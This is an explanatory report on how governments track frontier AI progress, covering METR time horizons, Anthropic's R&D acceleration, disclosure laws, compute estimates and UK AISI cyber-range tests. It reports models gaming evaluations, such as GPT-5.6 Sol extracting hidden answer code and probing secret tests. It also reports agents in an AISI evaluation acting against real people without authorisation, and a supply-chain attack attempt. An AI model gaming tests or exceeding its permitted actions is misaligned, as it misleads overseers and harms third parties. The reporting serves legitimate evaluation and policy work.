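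METR has few timed tasks because they are expensive. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's authors, explained in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) that the team made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. It had already spent more than $150,000. Longer tasks are even more expensive to time. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that human times in the November suite are again mostly estimates, which is unsurprising given the expense.

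The choice of tasks has a similarly large effect. About 15% of the January suite was public, and leaving those tasks out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Most of the drop came from a handful of research tasks on which the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR suspects that the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter. METR's March note gives several defensible readings of the same model:

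| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Errors in the human times affect the estimated rate of progress less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, but the doubling time does not change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

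However, an error that grows with the length of the task would change the rate. Suppose METR's times were right for one-hour tasks but twice the true value for 27-hour tasks. The real growth since March 2025 would then be from one hour to 13.5 hours, and the doubling time would be 5.3 months instead of 4.2. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot rule out. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short, and the real growth would be faster than it looks.

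### When models outgrow the tasks

A suite can only measure horizons within the range of its tasks. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The January suite had no tasks over 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

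The chart gained no more models between May and the November update, so governments that relied on it had no new measurements for more than six months. Several stronger models came out in that time. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would more than triple over such a gap.

Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another case it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. Counting them as successes would credit the model with work it had not done, but a model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it honestly, so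 counting them all as failures could understate its ability.

### Whether one doubling equals another

News reports often treat a doubling of the time horizon as a doubling of ability. For example, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure supports such a claim, because equal steps on any of them, as on the Epoch index, may not be equal improvements.

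Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared this with how long it takes humans. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely rose between tasks of about two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

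GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so the leading models crossed this flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025. Some of the rapid growth in those years may reflect tasks that took people longer but weren't much harder for AI. Doublings since then probably represent larger improvements. Nguyen and Fithian dispute only the assumption that equal multiples reflect equal progress, not the exponential growth in the horizon.

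### Work that needs judgement

METR built its original suite from tasks whose results a program can check. Much of the work that governments care about can't be checked this way. A program can test whether code runs, but deciding whether a research plan is worth funding takes judgement.

By September METR was looking beyond its old suite. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks before release, one of which used a collection of rated conceptual arguments. The November update added more tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says the staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar",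 while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

On coding and optimisation, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Mythos 5 showed both patterns. It solved software tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, but on an open-ended research task it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

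Results on tasks that need judgement suggest that AI is improving, but they don't show how fast. There are few such tasks, and METR grades the evaluation designs against a standard, so the grades can't be converted into hours. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. A government can therefore estimate the speed of progress in work that can be checked, but for work that needs judgement it knows little more than the direction.

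### The dispute over realism

Witkin argues in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that the chart's tasks are too unlike office work for people to use it to predict the replacement of office workers. METR concedes that its tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are more self-contained than real jobs. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would be faster. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do.

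METR replies that unrealistic tasks distort the length of the horizons more than their growth rate. In a follow-up study, it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly in length. Those for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the horizons for software and computer use both doubled every 3.6 months, computer use would lag about 19 to 24 months behind software.

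Witkin disagreed in a later comment at Transformer, arguing that the other benchmarks share the weaknesses of METR's suite. He said that many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are similarly artificial, and developers tune their models for all of them. A shared error could produce the same trend across all the benchmarks. METR admits that such tuning is hard to avoid, because developers can turn any automatically scored task into training material.

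If the gap between AI performance on the tests and on real work stays constant, performance on real work follows the same trend with a delay. But if developers train mainly on the kinds of tasks that appear in the tests, the gap grows and the chart overstates the pace of progress on real work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tried to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. According to Faisal, the analysis found that the 80% horizon for real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

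A gap that large is plausible, especially since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. The exact ratio is less reliable because Naam derived the METR figures from the models' scores on the Epoch index instead of measuring the horizons directly. METR's 80% figures are also disputed. The essay *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the data and argues that they are about ten times too high because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. If so, this problem accounts for most of Naam's gap, leaving only a three- or fourfold difference. METR's own checks, however, mostly suggested somewhat longer 80% horizons.

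The slower growth at OpenAI would be a more serious problem for METR's reply than the gap itself, because a constant gap cannot explain slower growth. But the data cover only four months at one company, and employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved.

### Testing for acceleration

If progress is speeding up, a planner who extends the past trend in a straight line will expect future systems to arrive later than they do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: Epoch's capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming.

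The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, which represents a constant rate of progress. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. A flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly, so they judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted the curve to the early models, compared its forecast for the next six months with what happened, then added another data point and repeated the test.

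On the first three measures, a single straight line since 2023 predicted clearly worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. Two separate lines described the data best overall, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, there was a one-time jump, followed by progress about two to three times as fast. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found could account for part of the jump in METR's horizon, because that jump took place largely within the same range.

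The result is strong evidence that the pace changed, but much weaker evidence about what comes next. Two straight lines imply that progress will continue at its new speed, while several other curves that did well imply that it will keep accelerating. Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such tight conditions. The data also included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real change.

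The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their efforts. Reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, works best when a program can check millions of answers with little computing power. It is much harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm. An index made mostly of verifiable tasks will therefore capture the fastest gains and may overstate progress elsewhere.

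The WeirdML results suggest that gains can be uneven even among verifiable tasks. They don't prove that progress lags on work that is harder to verify, because a program scores WeirdML's tasks too. Testing that claim properly would require scores for judgement-heavy work across several generations of models, and Epoch AI found that few benchmarks have such a long record.

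## Finding out what developers have not made public

Tests of public models lag behind the current state of AI because developers have stronger models that they have not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who described internal models far more powerful than any the companies had released. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

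Developers also use unreleased models to build the next ones. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. He said the model had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. An official who tests only public models will therefore miss the best systems and part of the reason new ones arrive so quickly.

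### How large the gap is

Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement. Anthropic is the only developer whose data allow a closer estimate of this gap. In November 2026 METR published a chart of Anthropic's released and unreleased models, scored on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The chart dates each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

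In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used the chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September. The internal model led by about five points on average. Other methods of calculation gave 4.5 to 5.4 points, depending partly on how they treated a period when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable. According to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, the chart's recent trend is about 29 points a year, so five points is about two months of progress. The smallest gaps dprkay found were about 1.7 points, or three weeks. Two months is an average, so the gap must sometimes have been longer.

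If a point on Anthropic's scale is the same size as one on Epoch AI's, a five-point lead would raise a score of 50% to about 60% on WeirdML and 74% on ARC-AGI. That is a clear lead, but perhaps a smaller one than "far more powerful" suggests. The chart ends in September and Mills's sources were speaking in November, so it can't show whether that description was accurate.

The two-month estimate may also be too low. A small research team may use a model before most employees can, and if a company never releases a model, the public can catch up only through other models. Developers can also spend much more computing power on a problem than an ordinary customer can, so they may get better results from the same model.

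Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. If progress speeds up, the same delay covers a larger difference in capability. At Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 points a year, a two-month delay amounted to 2.5 points, half what it does now. Patel thinks the delay will also grow, because a release requires safeguards, legal work and extra training in things like slide design, none of which helps a company build its next model. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that revenue from customers pays for more computing power, so a developer that stopped releasing its best models could lose money it needs for research.

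### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Governments could learn about unreleased models from outside assessors that a developer gives access to. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI's contribution to the research.

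METR's work took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. It saw the company's records of what the models could do, which is less direct than testing them.

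Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The published evidence for this comes from Anthropic's index:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
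| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore cannot rule out that progress barely sped up. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

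METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck likely to hold progress back. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

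Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say only where a conclusion depended on redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

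That is a stronger reason to keep the details from competitors than from a government that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

METR depended on Anthropic in other ways too. The company could refuse individual requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

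The private data did show that one of Anthropic's public statements was too cautious. In August the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. From numbers in that report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government reading only the public version would have known roughly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not that the models might have crossed the threshold.

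### How readers interpreted the estimate

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, treated the assessment as a reason to expect much faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which put the world five months ahead of their scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, by which they roughly mean that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

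The figure of 1.7 depends on METR's estimates, so it is at least as uncertain as they are. If overall progress were 1.3 times as fast and AI accounted for 80% of the gain, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2. If overall progress were three times as fast, the factor would be about 2.5. The forecast for 2027 is therefore much less certain than the finding that progress has sped up.

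Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and compute still does, algorithmic progress would have to triple, from one unit to three, to raise the total from two units to four.

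Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and this computing power matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The match weakly supports Cotra's calculation. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it had little value as evidence about risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

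Cotra's calculation also assumes that compute for experiments kept to its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that assumption. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

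A company would need about 7.4 times as much labour to triple software progress with labour alone. If it also tripled its R&D compute, it would need only three times as much labour. After accounting for this extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding on training compute does not resolve the objection, because compute for experiments is a separate input.

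The published scores would also fit a one-time jump followed by a moderate speed-up. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that it matched a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, then progress at 1.63 times the earlier slope. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no speed-up afterwards. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone would be consistent with a single jump, and that the continuing acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are added. If so, access to the internal models changed the conclusion as well as making it more precise.

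In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that this would lead to runaway progress towards superintelligence. Progress has roughly doubled without a compute shortage stopping it, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still slow progress later.

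These disputes matter for planning because an acceleration caused by AI can lead to further acceleration, while one caused by hiring or a larger model may not. There is much more agreement about whether Anthropic has sped up at all. The assessment also gives some idea of how badly outsiders can misjudge a company from public evidence. Less than three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November.

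### What the law makes developers disclose

Legal duties could give governments information regularly, without waiting for companies to invite assessors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of any imminent risk of death or serious injury.

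One part of SB 53 does cover models that only the company uses. A large developer must, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets, send the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from internal use. The office learns what the company concluded about the danger, but the law does not require the company to report test scores or when staff began using a model. California's public-records law exempts these summaries, so outside experts may never see them.

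New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors can examine more than a company chooses to disclose, but if the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in the year between audits.

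The European Union's AI Act can provide earlier warning. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations in training, so the notice can come before the model's release. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and keep technical documents that the Commission's AI Office can demand. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice send the office a safety report by the time the model goes on the market, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

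However, the Act's preamble says that its rules for these models should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. A developer could argue that this describes a model it uses only for research. If that argument succeeded, the EU would know least about research-only models, which are the hardest to assess without the developer's help.

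None of these provisions requires a company to report regularly what its best unreleased model can do. Incident reports may reveal this by accident. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face, which Mills says involved unreleased models, showed how capable such models were at hacking. But a government that relies on incidents learns about a capability only after it has caused trouble, and may never learn about capabilities that haven't caused any.

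So far, securities law and voluntary publication have revealed more about Anthropic's pace. In the registration document for its share sale, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra describes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the report it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Governments should read such documents, but a company files a registration document only when it sells shares, and it can change what it publishes voluntarily.

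### Computing power, electricity and money

A government can learn something about a developer without its cooperation by measuring what goes into a model. If an analyst knows how many chips a company used and for how long, the calculation is:

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose that 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. They perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times California's threshold. If the analyst knows only that the run lasted between 60 and 120 days at 30% to 50% of peak speed, the total is between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 5.2 × 10²⁶. That whole range is above the threshold, so the analyst can tell that the model falls under the law, but the range is too wide to rank the model against a close rival.

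Analysts can also estimate the computation used to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters by its number of training tokens, then by six. This method requires fewer assumptions about hardware, but leading developers rarely publish either number.

Analysts can estimate how many chips a data centre runs from its electricity use. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, a data centre that draws 150 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them. Chip sales provide another check, although analysts must guess how long old chips stay in service. Across nine chip designs, Epoch AI found that the time from a chip's release to the last known model trained on it ranged from 0.3 to 6.5 years, with a median of 2.1. Neither source shows whether the chips are training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions.

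This uncertainty matters less when comparing countries. The UN panel reports that the United States has 75% of computing power, which is good evidence of where the largest models can be trained. But that figure covers only known clusters and doesn't measure how good the models in them are.

Better algorithms weaken the link between computing power and capability. If researchers learn to reach the same performance with a third of the compute, a company can train a much better model in the same data centre with the same electricity. In METR's assessment, Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, and faster growth in training compute was not the reason. An official who tracked only the size of Anthropic's training runs would have missed the change.

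Revenue can mislead in a different way, because the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even if none of them is growing faster than before. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. At rates of 3.5-fold and tenfold, their combined revenue would grow 4.2-fold in a year if Anthropic started with a tenth of the total, and 6.8-fold if it started with half. Revenue is better evidence of demand for released products than of what a company has kept back.

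### Metrics for the automation of AI research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that would show how far AI has taken over AI research, and whether people can still oversee the work. Several exist in some form, but few amount to a regular series:

| Metric | Collection so far |
|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on research tasks | Developers and testers publish results, mostly for software engineering |
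| 2. Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Occasional studies |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage by AI | Some related tests, few in real company systems |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Developers publish results with new models |
| 5. Fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Outside estimates; Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on algorithmic progress |
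| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Anthropic surveys and polls its staff |
| 7. Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | No known public series |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | No known public series |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | No known public series |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Developers disclose some incidents, with no common count |
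| 11. Number and performance of researchers | METR saw Anthropic's headcount |
| 12. Division of compute between activities | OpenAI publishes some figures on research agents |
| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | No known public series |
| 14. Actions AI may take without approval | No known public series |

OpenAI's figures illustrate what regular reporting could show. Liberty reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research division was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. That is more than $150,000 over 250 working days. These figures show heavy use but don't measure how much the agents contributed, since an agent can work all day on an experiment that turns out to be useless.

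Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If a company lets AI make more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-produced work become more common, that is more worrying than either change alone. Neither metric has a known public data series. Developers would first have to agree on which decisions count as high-stakes and build systems to track defects.

The paper suggests that governments set up confidential reporting for four metrics: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, the division of compute, and compute's share of research spending. SB 53 already covers the most serious attempts at subversion, because its definition of a critical incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Reporting on the other three metrics would require new rules or voluntary agreements.

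Chan and colleagues say governments could protect commercial secrets by collecting the figures as industry-wide totals. With so few leading developers, though, a total could hide a sharp increase at one company, which is what a government would most want to know about. If four companies had equal compute and used the same share of it for automated research, one company doubling its share would raise the industry's share by only a quarter.

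## Testing AI models inside government

A government with its own testers does not have to rely on what developers choose to disclose. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body whose staff can examine advanced models. If a developer cooperates, these staff can test a model before its release and with its safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

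### Three public bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before release, and in 2025 AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

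The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

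Only the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers to demand access to models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks. Since August 2026, it can fine a company that refuses access. The Act doesn't require the office to test every new model.

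| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | AI Act |
| Staff | Over 30 technical staff in 2024 | "Tiny", with no permanent leader in November 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, across all its duties |
| Funding | Government money that AISI calls "substantial" | Commerce Department; bill to authorise funding advanced in June 2026 | European Commission |
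| Main publications | Test results, methods and a trends report | Tests of Chinese models, up to the summer of 2026 | Guidelines and a code of practice for developers |

A voluntary arrangement with a company can give testers earlier and fuller access than a rarely used legal power, but the company can withdraw. Changes in government can also limit what the public learns. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the American centre had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, says the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

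That could bring test results to decision-makers sooner, but it also makes it easier for them to influence the findings. Outsiders can't check whether they have unless the findings are published. Tucker found similar secrecy in August around a new federal process for advanced AI (*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, 2026). Partners still publish some of the work. In October, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

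### From agreement to published result

The institute and the developer first agree on which version of the model to test. A public model usually comes with separate filters that block dangerous requests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested three American models with these filters off, but left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models. The scores therefore reflect what the models can do, which may be much more than the public can get them to do.

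Testers then choose the tasks and the computing budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes two kinds of hacking test. Narrow tasks each test a specific skill, and their difficulty ranges from technically minded beginner to expert with more than ten years' experience. To compare new models with old ones, the institute uses 70 of these tasks and gives a model five attempts at each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eight of the 70 are at expert level, so solving one more raises the expert score by 12.5 percentage points. The second kind, a cyber range, is a simulated computer network that the model must attack from start to finish.

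Staff also examine how the model reached its answers. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Testing can itself cause harm. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack, and tightened the security of its test systems. An institute needs such containment to safely test a model's full capabilities, which makes official testing more expensive.

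Finally, AISI decides who gets the results. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models but had mostly shared its findings within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That month it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of tests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

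According to the cyber chapter, models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly 10% in early 2024. The length of cyber tasks they could complete without help was doubling about every eight months, or growing slightly less than threefold a year. In May 2026 AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models exceeded its previous trends. By late November it had not published a second edition of the report, so an official who relied on the report alone would have missed the year's largest jumps.

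### The simulated company networks

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the original version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version succeeded in six of ten.

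There were too few attempts to show that the newer version was better. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first success was more informative, because it showed that AI could complete the whole attack. But the range had no active defenders or defensive software, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker to find.

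The institute then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. A security company helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had beaten the range in every completed run without human help.

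*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and that an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one-in-20 chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

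The five hours in the headline are also well below the time a typical run takes. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several features of the test made success easier than it would be against a well-defended company:

- OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the public versions of the models.
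- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no people or AI systems watched for the attack and responded.
- One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models better starting access than the institute had intended, so they could skip part of the attack.

Other features of the test make its result hard to apply elsewhere, but don't show whether it is too high or too low. The network was small and lacked the cloud services, real users and ageing systems that are common in real companies. Zorz also notes that the institute considered ways its result might be too low. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have helped the models. The institute also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

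The comparison with an earlier OpenAI model is more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated in June, failed every time on the same range, so the missing defenders and the mistaken starting access cannot alone explain why the later models succeeded. Those models might still have failed on a network without these weaknesses.

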